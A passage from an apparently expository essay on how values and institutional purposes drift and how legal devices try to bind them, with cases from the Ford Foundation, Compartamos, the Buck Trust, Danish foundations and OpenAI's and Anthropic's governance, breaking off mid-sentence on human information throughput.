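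No such test exists for the Brazilian viewers, and the census did not record their attitudes. Fertility fell more in the years after novelas about people who rose in society. This fits the instrumental reading, since viewers may have concluded that small families help people get ahead. Parents also named babies after characters, which fits less well because it brings no obvious advantage. Perhaps viewers admired the characters and began to want lives like theirs. The study is good evidence that television changed viewers' behaviour, but weak evidence about whether it changed their final goals.

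We can also learn about a goal from how people apply it in different situations. The Kenyan girls became less willing to accept violence from husbands and fathers but, if anything, more willing to accept it in politics. Friedman and colleagues conclude that schooling had strengthened the girls' desire for personal autonomy but had not led them to reject violence as such. That desire could be a new final goal, or an old one that the girls now had more confidence to express.

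### The case for stability

Some values persist even when families move to another continent. The research on the medieval Church found that the children of immigrants in Europe differed in trust and conformity according to where their mothers came from. In *Culture* (2009), Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli found a similar pattern in family size among women born in the United States to immigrant parents. Women whose parents came from countries with higher birth rates in 1950 tended to have more children, although all the women had grown up under American laws and institutions.

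Nunn (2022), in *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior*, describes this kind of persistence as tradition. Following tradition makes sense when working everything out afresh would take a lot of effort and the world resembles the one people's ancestors lived in. But Nunn points out that traits which evolve slowly can be a poor fit after the world changes. Persistence over a generation or two is therefore compatible with large changes over centuries. It also doesn't show that the values are final goals, since people can inherit beliefs and habits in the same way.

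There is better evidence that broad motives have stayed stable. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. If societies this different agree so closely, their common ancestors probably cared about much the same things.

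However, people who share all seven values can still disagree about which comes first. A judge who puts family above fairness will help a guilty cousin, while one with the opposite priorities will convict him. The more broadly we define a final goal, the easier it is to conclude that people still hold it. Nearly everyone in history has wanted security, affection and respect, but people have pursued them both by keeping slaves and by abolishing slavery.

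### Hanson's worry about cultural drift

Any change in values could be an improvement, a mistake or neither. The economist Robin Hanson fears that much of it is a mistake. He argues that people's great advantage over other animals is copying useful behaviour from each other, and that natural selection among cultures once removed harmful norms. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that this process needs enough variety between cultures, and strong enough selection, to keep up with environmental change and random drift.

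Hanson thinks that these conditions still hold for technology and business, where many firms compete and bad methods fail quickly. They hold less well for norms that a whole society shares, because there are now fewer separate cultures and a bad norm rarely destroys one. The students could improve the wheel without understanding it because they saw its speed after every attempt. Nobody gets such a measurement for a norm about marriage or family size. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), Hanson wrote that rapid changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason".

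Low fertility is his main example. In *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that even people who don't care whether their behaviour is adaptive should care about this, because lineages with maladaptive behaviour die out and can then achieve nothing else. He suggests that small, fast-growing groups could one day replace today's dominant culture, as Christians once took over the Roman Empire, and then drift too. He sees no easy solution.

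Hanson's forecast depends on such groups keeping their own norms for centuries. A commenter in the forum thread *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* doubts they would, and thinks the Amish might rediscover liberal values as their population grows. The objection is reasonable, since teaching is imperfect among the Amish too. A reader of Overcoming Bias raised the deeper problem that it is unclear what "maladaptive" means for values. A norm can leave someone with fewer descendants and still serve what they want. Hanson's argument gives people a reason to care about descendants only if they have goals that extend far beyond their own lives.

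### Moral learning and the choice of a standard

Others see many of the same changes as moral learning. Another reader of Overcoming Bias said that most of what Hanson describes is a shift from irrational to rational norms. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a more careful case in a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery. She argued that power biases moral judgement, because people who benefit from a practice can ignore complaints from those it harms. On her account, people learn when those harmed can challenge the practice and when experience tests the arguments for it.

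This account judges a change by how it came about. The Kenyan girls' rejection of beatings is a plausible case of learning, because they were among the people exposed to the violence and had gained knowledge and confidence. The Chinese textbooks are a less plausible case, because officials chose the conclusions before pupils had considered the arguments. But changes often involve both learning and propaganda. Abolitionists also used propaganda, and a textbook written to persuade can contain true statements.

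We can't settle the matter by asking whether people approve of how values changed, because the answer depends on whom we ask. Suppose an earlier generation gives family continuity a weight of 0.8 and personal freedom a weight of 0.2, and a later generation reverses the weights. Between the two generations, continuity falls from 80 to 30 on some scale, and freedom rises from 20 to 90. The weighted total then falls from 68 to 42 under the earlier generation's weights but rises from 32 to 78 under the later generation's.

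| Whose standard | Score at the start | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 68 | 42 |
| Later generation | 32 | 78 |

Society got much worse by the earlier generation's standard but more than doubled its score by the later generation's. People judge by the values they now have, so the later generation would probably approve even if its values had changed at random. Its approval is therefore no evidence that anyone learned anything. For the same reason, the earlier generation's disapproval is weak evidence of a mistake, unless it would still disapprove after hearing the arguments and living with the results.

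The standard for goal preservation is the set of goals an agent has before a change, since those are the only goals it can use when deciding whether to risk the change. A devout farmer in 1500 might have been delighted to learn that nearly all his descendants' children would survive, but horrified at how few of them would pray.

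## Case histories of institutions that left their purpose

The farmer's descendants came to want different things over many generations. An institution's founder can lose control of its goals much sooner, even if nobody's values change.

A founder who hires staff, appoints a board and leaves an endowment can do far more than one person could, and the work can continue after the founder dies. But the staff and board then make the decisions, and if they pursue their own goals instead, the institution moves away from the founder's purpose. This is known as mission drift. Omohundro's proxy agents raise the same problem, and the textile owners near Mumbai tried to avoid it by hiring relatives.

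### Four ways an institution can drift

Before the First World War, the German Social Democrats built the first socialist party with a million members. Robert Michels, a sociologist who was active in the party from 1902 to 1907, argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that a small group of leaders had come to control it despite its democratic principles. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* quotes his summary, "Who says organization says oligarchy." A large party needs full-time officials to run its finances, newspapers and negotiations. They gain skills and contacts that ordinary members lack, which makes them hard to replace. A worker who becomes an official also earns more and lives differently, and could lose this if the party split or the government banned it. Officials therefore start to put the party's survival ahead of its aims.

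Even Jacobin's critical essay *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that large parties tend to develop this way. Michels called this an "iron law", but there are exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues described an American printers' union in which two parties competed for office and members regularly voted leaders out.

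Robert Merton described a second mechanism in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who wanted to become an American citizen. Officials refused because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years, having been away in Antarctica working for an American expedition. Merton argued that organisations need reliable officials, so they use promotions and pensions to reward people who follow the rules. Officials then become attached to the rules themselves, and "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". In Bostrom's terms, an instrumental goal has become a final one, so this mechanism does change what people want. That change is hard to confirm from behaviour, though, because an official who follows a rule for fear of punishment will act just like one who values the rule for its own sake.

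Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is about dependence on outside supporters. The United States government set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region. To win local support, the TVA ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges. The colleges had close ties to better-off farmers, and the TVA ended up siding with them against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor tenants. Selznick called this co-optation, bringing outsiders into an organisation's decisions so that they will not threaten it. A later historical reanalysis, *Power Plays*, places more emphasis on open conflict and domination in the TVA's early years, so the TVA may not be a clear example of co-optation.

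An institution can also achieve its purpose and then adopt a new one. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had survived polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight the disease. Its March of Dimes appeal asked radio listeners to send dimes to the White House. According to PBS's *Polio Crusade*, by 1954 the foundation attracted nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were greater threats. After a successful vaccine arrived in 1955, the foundation had much less need for its national network of volunteers.

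David Sills studied these volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957). He asked what happens to such an organisation once its job is done, as e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* explains. Usually it takes up a new goal, which sociologists call a succession of goals. The foundation dropped polio from its name in 1958 and went on to campaign against birth defects. In a newspaper column that January, reproduced in the FDR Library's *Eleanor Roosevelt* (2011), Roosevelt's widow Eleanor was delighted that the foundation saw its achievements "not as an ending, but as a beginning".

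The foundation should have closed if its purpose was to defeat polio, but if it existed to protect children from crippling illness, closing would have wasted a network that had taken twenty years to build.

### Henry Ford II's resignation letter

Edsel Ford, the president of the Ford Motor Company, started the Ford Foundation in 1936 with a $25,000 cheque. Its stated purpose, quoted in Automotive History's *May 8, 1956*, was to serve "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". A 1935 rise in inheritance and profits taxes may also have influenced his decision, according to a historian cited by Cutlip.

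Until 1950 the Ford Foundation gave away little more than a million dollars a year, much of it to Detroit causes such as the symphony orchestra and the Henry Ford Hospital. Then, with a fortune in Ford shares that the family had left it, it became a national and international institution. In 1955 alone it committed to giving away more than 600 million dollars.

Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, chaired the board until 1956 and remained a trustee until he resigned in December 1976, the last family member on the board. In a letter quoted by the Capital Research Center, a conservative critic of large foundations, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that its work showed little recognition of this. He thought the statement would shock many professional staff in philanthropy, but he did not accuse them of wanting to abolish capitalism. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the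 Fords* reports that he only suggested that the system that made the foundation possible was probably worth preserving, and asked the trustees to consider what they owed it.

The Capital Research Center argues that by 1977 the foundation had abandoned both Detroit and free enterprise. This partly fits Michels's account, because professional staff and trustees had replaced the family and could follow their own view of what the public needed.

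The foundation's defenders can reply that its founding statement mentions neither Detroit nor capitalism. In 1969 it gave a million dollars to the group that created *Sesame Street*, which was clearly educational, though Edsel Ford could hardly have planned for children's television in 1936. The foundation also expanded beyond Detroit while Henry Ford II was chairman, so it is hard to blame that change on people who took over from the family. And Edsel died in 1943, so his son's opinion in 1976 is weak evidence of what he would have wanted.

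The defence succeeds largely because the stated purpose is so broad that trustees could justify almost any gift as serving "the public welfare", including gifts Edsel would have hated. In its own account, the Ford Foundation accepts that the quarrel hurt its reputation and alienated some of the family. The foundation and the family began to reconcile during Detroit's bankruptcy in 2013, according to Fortune (2024).

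### Compartamos and the price of a small loan

Compartamos began in 1990 as a Mexican microfinance charity, making very small loans, mostly to poor women in rural areas. The best account of what happened next is by CGAP (2007), a group of aid agencies that promotes financial services for the poor and was one of Compartamos's donors.

Inflation soared in Mexico in 1995, and Compartamos raised its interest rate to more than 100 per cent a year to cover its costs. When inflation fell, Compartamos's leaders considered lowering the rate but kept it high so that profits could pay for expansion, because they wanted to reach a million women as quickly as possible. CGAP considers this defensible, because a charity has no owners to enrich and all the profit would eventually serve poor Mexicans.

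In 2000 Compartamos moved its lending into a company with private shareholders, which could raise more money. The number of borrowers had been growing by 24 per cent a year. It then grew by 46 per cent a year, from about 64,000 in 2000 to 617,000 in 2006. At the old rate, Compartamos would have had about 233,000 borrowers in 2006.

The shareholders sold 30 per cent of the company on the stock market in April 2007 for about 450 million dollars. At that price the whole company was worth more than 1.5 billion dollars, about 250 times the roughly 6 million they had paid for all their shares. About 150 million dollars of the proceeds went to private shareholders. Most of the rest went to the original charity, to ACCION (an American non-profit) and to the World Bank's investment arm.

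Much of this gain came from borrowers. In 2005 Compartamos earned about 88 dollars for every 100 it had lent. Running costs took 36 of these, borrowing costs 14, taxes 11 and bad loans 3, which left a profit of 24. CGAP calculated that the interest Compartamos earned on its loans could have fallen from 86 per cent to 68 if it had made only the normal return on capital for Mexican banks. That would have saved a borrower about 80 dollars a year on a loan of 440 dollars, the average in 2006.

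The Star Tribune (2008) reported that Muhammad Yunus, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize for pioneering such loans, regarded Compartamos as no better than a loan shark. In *What Would Leland Stanford Do?*, Lewis (2007) accepted that lenders must cover their costs but asked why poor borrowers should also pay for investors' profits.

The founders, Carlos Danel and Carlos Labarthe, were still running the bank and defended it in *A Letter to Our Peers*, where they wrote that microfinance has to be sustainable and that its main contribution is to expand the market. MicroCapital reports that the bank passed a million clients in 2008. High rates were also common in Mexico, where the microlender FINCA earned about 89 per cent on its loans. Very small loans are expensive to administer anywhere.

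The defence is strongest for the years before 2000, when Compartamos had few other ways to pay for growth. CGAP argues that social investors later competed to invest in lenders like Compartamos, so it could probably have grown quickly at lower rates. An experiment described by Innovations for Poverty Action supports this view. Researchers varied the interest rate on the bank's main loan for women by region. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2013) found that lower rates attracted more borrowers and left profits about the same.

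Reaching more borrowers is also only a means to an end if the final goal is to reduce poverty. In a separate randomised trial of Compartamos loans, published in 2015, Manuela Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman found no transformative effects on household income, spending or well-being. A bank can therefore meet its target for borrowers without doing much to reduce poverty.

Compartamos charged high interest rates before and after 2000, but after 2000 its profits belonged partly to private owners. Three organisations with development aims still held about two-thirds of the shares until the 2007 sale, and CGAP found it troubling that they had not insisted on better terms for borrowers. CGAP also admitted that its $2 million grant in 1996 had set no conditions on future interest rates or profits. It had assumed that the leaders' motives, or competition, would keep both reasonable.

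### What studies of many lenders found

Estimating how often microlenders drift requires data on more than one bank. In *Microfinance mission drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) studied 379 lenders in 74 countries, using data from 1998 to 2008. Their main measure was average loan size. Poorer people usually borrow less, so average loans should have grown if lenders were abandoning the poor.

The average loan was slightly smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average income in developing countries nearly doubled over roughly the same period. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones, and the share of lending in rural areas rose. The only sign of drift was that lenders reported a weaker preference for lending to women. Critics were partly right about the mechanism, since loans tended to grow when a lender made more profit per client. But loans also tended to shrink when costs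 per client fell, and costs mattered more than profits.

These averages could mask drift at some lenders if others moved towards poorer clients. All the lenders had also paid for a rating, usually to attract outside funding, so the sample may not represent the smallest charities or those that had closed.

Loan size is a rough guide to poverty as well. CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* points out that lenders keep first loans small to limit their risk, and lend more once a client has repaid. At Compartamos the average loan rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006, partly because the bank relaxed a strict limit on first loans and nearly all new clients then chose the largest loan available. Loan size also does not reflect the interest rate. Even after this rise, Compartamos made unusually small loans for a country as rich as Mexico, so it could do well on loan size while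 charging the rates that outraged its critics.

Newer research is more mixed. In *From NGOs to Banks* (2017), Bert D'Espallier and colleagues followed charities that became shareholder-owned lenders and found that interest rates tended to fall after the change, but the average loan grew. Patrick Reichert's 2018 review of the field found that studies' results on conflict between financial and social aims depended partly on how they measured each. The evidence is against a general move away from serving the poor, but it doesn't rule out such a move at particular lenders, especially after a change of ownership.

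### Why famous cases mislead

People write about institutions that drift from their founders' purpose because the stories are interesting. Suppose 100 of 1,000 institutions drift badly, and researchers write case histories of half of those but only 2 per cent of the other 900. There would be 50 histories of drift and 18 of institutions that kept to their purpose, so nearly three-quarters of the histories would describe drift even though only a tenth of the institutions drifted.

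Microfinance has an example of the imbalance. Mersland and Strøm cite a thorough case study of a lender in Bangladesh that grew more efficient with no significant drift, but that lender is far less well known than Compartamos. The opposite error is also possible, because an institution that refused to compromise may have run out of money and left few records. To estimate how common drift is, researchers would have to list institutions and record their purposes at founding, then follow all of them, including the ones that closed.

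Case histories are still useful for showing that a mechanism can operate. The Compartamos records show how a policy originally meant to help future borrowers came to enrich private owners, which an average across 379 lenders could not show.

### Telling drift from reinterpretation

An institution that never changed its methods would fail its founder too, as Balchen's officials failed whoever wrote the residence rule. The most useful test is whether the founder would have made the same change knowing what the later decision-makers knew. A dead founder can't be asked, but records can help. A change that follows new information is more likely to be a reinterpretation, while one that mainly benefits the people who made it deserves more suspicion.

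The March of Dimes does fairly well. Its staff had jobs to protect, but the polio vaccine gave it an obvious reason to change, and the new cause was close to the old one. The TVA is harder to judge, because it might not have survived without local allies, and its founders might have accepted a worse farm programme to save the dams.

At Compartamos, the reason for charging high interest rates weakened after 2000, just as private owners began to profit from them. This looks more like drift, although the founders may have believed that only commercial investors could bring microfinance to millions of people. The founders made the change themselves, so it mainly threatened the purpose of the donors, who had relied on the founders to share it.

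The test is inconclusive for the Ford Foundation. Edsel Ford's articles of incorporation filled three typed pages and did not rank one kind of public welfare above another, so his trustees had little to interpret.

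## Legal and financial devices for holding an institution to its purpose

A binding device is a legal, financial or organisational arrangement meant to hold an institution to its founding purpose. How well it works depends largely on who has the power and motive to enforce it. Edsel Ford, for example, could have bound the Ford Foundation's trustees by writing into its articles that the money must go to Detroit, or to hospitals, but he would then have needed someone to enforce the rule after his death.

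### Restricted gifts and the Buck Trust

The simplest device is a gift with conditions. A donor leaves money in a charitable trust for a stated purpose, and trustees who spend it on anything else break the law. The donor is often dead and the gift rarely names the people who should benefit, so in the United States enforcement falls mainly to each state's attorney general, who has many other duties.

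If a charitable trust's purpose becomes impossible or impracticable, a court can redirect its money to a similar purpose. Lawyers call this doctrine cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". For example, a trust to treat a disease that has died out could pay for work on a related one.

The best-known test of its limits began with Beryl Buck, a widow from Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. She died in 1975 and left $7.6 million for the needy of Marin and for other charitable purposes in the county (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, 1998, *The San Francisco Foundation*). Most of it was shares in a private oil company, which Shell bought four years later at a far higher price. According to Quimbee's *In re Estate of Buck*, the trust eventually held about $340 million and had to pay out at least 5 per cent a year, or $17 million. That was about $75 a year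 per county resident.

The San Francisco Foundation, which ran the trust, also served poorer counties nearby. In *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, the foundation says it was giving Marin far more than all its other counties combined. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported complaints that the money had paid for a bicycle path in one of the richest towns and for houseboat berths. The foundation asked a court to let it spend some of the money elsewhere in the region, arguing that Buck could not have foreseen how large her gift would become.

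In August 1986, a Marin court rejected the San Francisco Foundation's request to spend Buck Trust money outside Marin County. Marin still had charitable needs, so trustees could still carry out the will, and cy-près did not let a court move money just because it would do more good elsewhere. The trust went to a new foundation in Marin. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) cites the decision as a main source for the facts of the case.

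The device held the money to Buck's words, but it is harder to say whether it served her wishes, since she wrote those words for a fund about one forty-fifth the size. *Beyond Donor Intent* proposes that when a purpose becomes outmoded, courts should ask what a reasonable donor would want rather than speculate about what the actual donor would have wanted. That could make disputes cheaper, but it would give the least protection to donors with unusual aims, who have the most reason to bind their trustees.

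A restriction can also fail because the donor left too little money to comply with it. The collector Albert Barnes required his foundation to leave his paintings where he had hung them, in a gallery outside Philadelphia. By 2004 the foundation was close to bankruptcy, and a judge let it move the collection to the city centre.

The law lets charities control property further into the future than private families can. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, it must become certain who owns a trust's property no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. If that person is a baby who lives to 90, the limit is 111 years. CALI's *Creation and Modification of Charitable Trusts* cites Texas cases in which the rule voids perpetual private trusts but does not apply to charitable ones. Several American states have relaxed or abolished the rule, so some families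 can now keep their wealth in trust for centuries.

### Shares with extra votes

A founder who sells shares to the public normally loses control as other people come to own more of the company. Many technology companies avoid this by issuing two classes of shares. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns a fraction f of all the shares has

10f / (10f + 1 − f)

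of the votes. This exceeds one half once f is above 1/11, so about 9 per cent of the shares is enough for a majority.

The founder enforces this device personally, which is also its weakness, because the founder may change their mind, grow old or leave the shares to children with other plans.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compares companies that give some shares extra votes with companies that have one vote per share. Investors valued the first group more highly on average when the companies went public, but the premium disappeared some six to nine years later. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported a similar pattern in a 2018 speech. At least seven years after going public, companies whose founders had permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to companies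 whose founders' extra votes had an expiry date.

Selection may explain part of this. Investors are eager to buy shares in the most promising companies, so the founders can insist on extra votes, and early valuations would be high even if those votes had no effect. Founders who agree to an expiry date may also differ from those who refuse one. Share prices measure what a company is worth to investors, so they could fall if a founder used the extra votes as intended, to put a social purpose ahead of profit.

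### Companies that foundations own

In Denmark, many company founders have given their controlling shares to a foundation whose charter requires it to preserve the company. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 such foundations, of which about 400 own economically significant companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the shipping company Maersk. The founder cannot take the shares back, and heirs cannot sell them. A government agency supervises the foundations, but their boards make the decisions.

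Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with tens of thousands of others, using data from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that a foundation-owned firm had a 30 per cent chance of surviving beyond 40 years, against 10 per cent for other firms.

This comparison is partly unfair because a founder typically sets up the foundation late in life, perhaps 30 years after starting the company. Firms that fail earlier never become foundation-owned. If every firm had a 3 per cent chance of closing each year, whoever owned it, about 30 per cent of all firms would reach age 40, compared with 74 per cent of those that passed to a foundation at age 30.

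To address this problem, Thomsen and his co-authors looked separately at firms that had already reached age 30. By age 60, 80 per cent of the ordinary firms had gone, compared with 30 per cent of the foundation-owned ones. They accept, however, that founders may choose a foundation because the company is already stable. After they adjusted for size, industry and profits, foundation-owned firms had about 36 per cent lower odds of closing or merging into another firm than firms in general. The gap between foundation-owned and family firms was smaller and could have been due to chance.

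Foundation ownership also has drawbacks. A foundation that refuses to give up control cannot raise much money by selling shares. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* mentions another objection, that nobody can take over a badly run foundation-owned company and replace its managers. Draheim and Franke (2017) found that foundation-owned firms in Germany performed slightly worse financially than similar firms. A company can also survive for a century without serving its founder's purpose, unless that purpose was survival.

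US law heavily penalises foundations that hold more than 20 per cent of a business, so American founders have looked for other arrangements. In 2022 the family of Yvon Chouinard, founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, gave all the company's voting shares, 2 per cent of the total, to a purpose trust that exists to protect the company's values. The family gave the other 98 per cent to a non-profit that spends the dividends on the environment. The people who control Patagonia therefore can't enrich themselves by raising its profits.

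A purpose trust has no beneficiary who could go to court if the trustees neglect their duty. English courts traditionally refused to recognise most such trusts for this reason, and American states that allow them let the founder name someone to enforce the terms. The Chouinard family still guides Patagonia's trust, so it has not yet faced the harder test of depending on people who never knew the founder.

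### How long constitutions last

National constitutions bind whole governments, but few have lasted a century. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, report that only 14 of the more than 900 written since 1789 have reached the age of 100, and that the average predicted lifespan is 19 years. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean of 17 years, and the publisher's description of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, gives a median of nine. A few very old constitutions pull the mean above the median.

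Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend, because a country that can't adjust its constitution eventually replaces it. Constitutions also last longer if they are detailed and if many groups helped to write them, since those groups may then unite to defend them. This support matters because courts can enforce a constitution only while governments obey their rulings.

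Norway's constitution dates from 1814 and is the second oldest still in force, after the United States Constitution. One parliament proposes an amendment, and a later parliament, chosen in a new election, must pass it by a two-thirds majority. The delay stops a temporary majority from rewriting the rules for itself. Norway has made 316 amendments this way.

The link with flexibility may also reflect selection, because politicians in a peaceful country may find it easier both to agree on amendments and to keep the constitution. Norway's constitution has survived without holding the country to all of its original purposes. The 1814 text gave the vote to property owners and civil servants, kept Jews out of the country, and forbade amendments that contradicted its spirit. It is still the same constitution in name, but it now serves a democracy that many of its drafters would have rejected.

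### The case against binding, and the reply

In 1757 the French economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot attacked charitable foundations in an article for Diderot's *Encyclopédie* (translated in *Encyclopedic Liberty*). He argued that even a founder with pure motives can't foresee what a gift will do. For example, shelters for "repentant women" admitted only those who could prove a debauched past. This rule kept the money for its intended purpose, but the shelters did nothing about the causes of debauchery. Turgot also claimed that free food had made Spain and parts of Italy poorer by rewarding idleness. His evidence was travellers' reports, and those places may have had more charity because they were already poor.

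Turgot's other main argument was that founders can't pass on their enthusiasm. He described hospital attendants who had stopped noticing the groans of the sick. Inspectors would not solve this, since they could be just as lazy or corrupt, and "supervisors themselves would need to be supervised". This objection applies to every device in this section, because each relies in the end on a court, an official or a board that somebody else would have to watch. *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* adds that foundations locked up capital that could have been invested productively.

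John Stuart Mill took up the argument in an 1833 essay on corporation and church property. He objected that a perpetual gift turns what a donor intended on a single day into a rule for centuries, though nobody knows whether the donor would have kept to it even the next day. In *Endowments* (1869), he defended keeping endowments, as long as the state can revise their terms once enough time has passed, because they can support ideas that neither the market nor the majority will pay for.

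The reply to Turgot is that people who can't bind the future will also do less in the present. Suppose a donor values a gift at 100 if it keeps its purpose and at 20 if later trustees redirect it, and could get 60 by spending the money now. If q is the chance of redirection, the donor should give only if

100(1 − q) + 20q > 60, which is the same as q < 0.5.

A law that made redirection easy might free old money for better uses but discourage new gifts. Companies face the same problem with their staff. Thomsen and colleagues argue that employees will be more loyal if they trust the owners not to dismiss them when doing so becomes profitable, and that this promise is more believable from owners who can't sell the company.

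A fixed rule gets riskier as it ages. If events have a 1 per cent chance each year of making a founder's instructions obsolete, the chance that they have done so is 26 per cent after 30 years and 63 per cent after 100. Giving successors a free hand also gets riskier over time, because they are increasingly distant from the founder. Norway's delay and Mill's waiting period are both meant to allow revision while making it hard for the people in charge to change the terms for their own convenience.

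### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has tried several legal and financial devices to hold itself to its purpose in about ten years. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. A non-profit has no shareholders to satisfy, but it can't raise money by selling shares, and advanced AI required more computing power than donations could buy.

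In 2019 the non-profit OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under its control. The subsidiary's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and the non-profit would get anything beyond that. The cap reserved extreme profits for the public, but investors who had not reached it had the same reason to want more profit as investors in any other company.

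In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but it was of little use if the staff could take their skills to another company. A law firm later concluded that the board had acted after a breakdown in trust, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, maintained that the board could no longer rely on what he told it.

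OpenAI next proposed to end the non-profit's control. In a 2025 open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, former employees and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to prevent this. The company dropped that part of the plan and completed a different restructuring in October 2025, which made the subsidiary a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint those directors. The foundation's stake was worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

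OpenAI removed its profit cap. Altman said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when many were competing. OpenAI presents the Foundation's stake as a way for its mission and its commercial success to advance together. Critics say the stake gives the Foundation a reason to want higher profits from the company it is supposed to restrain. At the start, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general did obtain a condition that directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions.

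Musk, who had left OpenAI's board and later started a rival company, sued in 2024. He wanted very large damages, and he wanted Altman removed and the restructuring reversed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in its defence that his donations were unconditional and that he had himself proposed a for-profit structure if he could control it.

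In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims against OpenAI because he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limit for a claim of breach of charitable trust as three years. The jury did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk said he would appeal, and an antitrust claim remained unresolved.

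Time limits on lawsuits protect organisations from being sued indefinitely over old decisions. But they also make gradual drift from an organisation's purpose hard to challenge, because a donor may not recognise the pattern until it is too late to sue over the early steps.

### Anthropic's trust and its pledge to pause

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority, and they choose their own successors.

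In 2023, a non-profit directly controlled OpenAI's business. Anthropic's trustees choose directors but do not run the company, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic describes this shareholder power as a safeguard in case the untested arrangement goes wrong. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* (2024) that the company had not published the size of the required majority, so outsiders couldn't tell how secure the trust was.

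Anthropic had also pledged, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. The board could revise the policy after consulting the trust, and in February 2026 the company removed the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

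That may be correct, and it resembles Turgot's point about foresight, since the people who wrote the pledge could not know how close the competition would be. But the new policy also suits a company that would lose money by pausing. The pledge mattered most when pausing would be expensive, such as when competition is close, so outsiders can rely much less on a pledge that lapses then.

The trust could not have settled this on its own, because it influences who sits on the board but leaves decisions to the board. Anthropic could have put the pledge in its corporate charter, so that changing it required shareholders' agreement. That would have made the pledge more believable, but if the company is right about its competitors, it would also have made a mistake harder to correct. No company can bind its rivals through its own charter, but a law that applied to every developer would weaken the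 argument from competition.

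## Measurements of human throughput and the limits they set on tools

Courts, boards and inspectors can hold an institution to its purpose only if they can keep up with what it does. The amount one person can read, decide and type in a day limits both this supervision and what a person can do with any tool that acts only when instructed. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed existing measurements from most of the past century and concluded that people operate at about 10 bits per second.

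### How to measure a person in bits

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among eight equally likely options carries three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If some options are more likely than others, a choice carries less information on average:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each option, and the sum runs over all of them. Someone who picks the same one of two options 99 per cent of the time conveys only about 0.08 bits per choice, because we could nearly always have guessed the choice.

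Take an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. If all the keys on a 32-key keyboard were equally likely, each keystroke would carry five bits. But English is very predictable, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character adds only about one bit for a reader who has seen the text before it. The typist's throughput is therefore

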